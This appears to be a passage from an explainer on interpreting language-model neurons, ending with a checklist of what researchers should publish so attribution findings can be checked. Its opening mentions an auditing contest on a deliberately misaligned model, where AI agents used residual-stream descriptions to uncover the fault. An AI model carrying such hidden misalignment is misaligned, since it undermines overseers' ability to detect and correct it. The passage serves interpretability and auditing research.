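The method describes the whole residual stream vector at one point, so it reveals little about which neurons were responsible. Its training rewards descriptions from which the vector can be rebuilt, but doesn't directly reward accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. They also ran a contest on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents using other tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

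No study of neurons has yet had an equally clear success with a naturally occurring fault in a model about to be released. Tigges and colleagues can predict from a description whether a neuron will fire, but that is not enough to predict what the model will do. Tracing the neurons that connect Dallas to Austin in a model explained a correct answer rather than a fault.

### What to report so that others can check

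Many of these disagreements would be easier to settle if researchers published enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. A heat map with a caption is not enough, since the baseline, the colour scale or the choice of example can change what it seems to show. A report on one decision should include:

- The exact model version, the complete input and any settings that affect the output, including hidden instructions such as a system prompt.
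- The output being explained. "The logit of 9.11 minus the logit of 9.8" is clear, while "the model's answer" is not.
- The attribution method, its settings and the baseline, with the reason for choosing that baseline.
- The raw scores, with their signs, and how the picture turns them into colours.
- For each important neuron, its layer, number and pole, its activation on this input, and how that compares with its usual range.
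- The texts or images used to interpret the neuron, how many the researchers looked at, and how they chose them.
- Every intervention, the replacement value and the size of the change in the output, even if the final answer stayed the same.
- The same intervention on randomly chosen neurons or regions of equal size.
- How many examples, neurons and steering strengths the researchers tried before choosing the ones they show.
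- A prediction about new inputs, written down before running the model, and how often it was right.
- The result of the simplest alternative, such as reading the prompt, searching for keywords or looking at similar training examples.

For the alarm network, such a report would take only a few lines, and a reader with the formulas could check every number. It should still give the interventions as well as the scores, because a score of 0.5 for each detector doesn't mean the alarm would be half as loud with one detector.

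Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on neurons in a commercial model with private weights. They can still test predictions about how the model will respond to new inputs, so these predictions are especially important to publish. A developer could also let an independent auditor choose the inputs and run the interventions, which would make it harder for the developer to show only the examples that worked.
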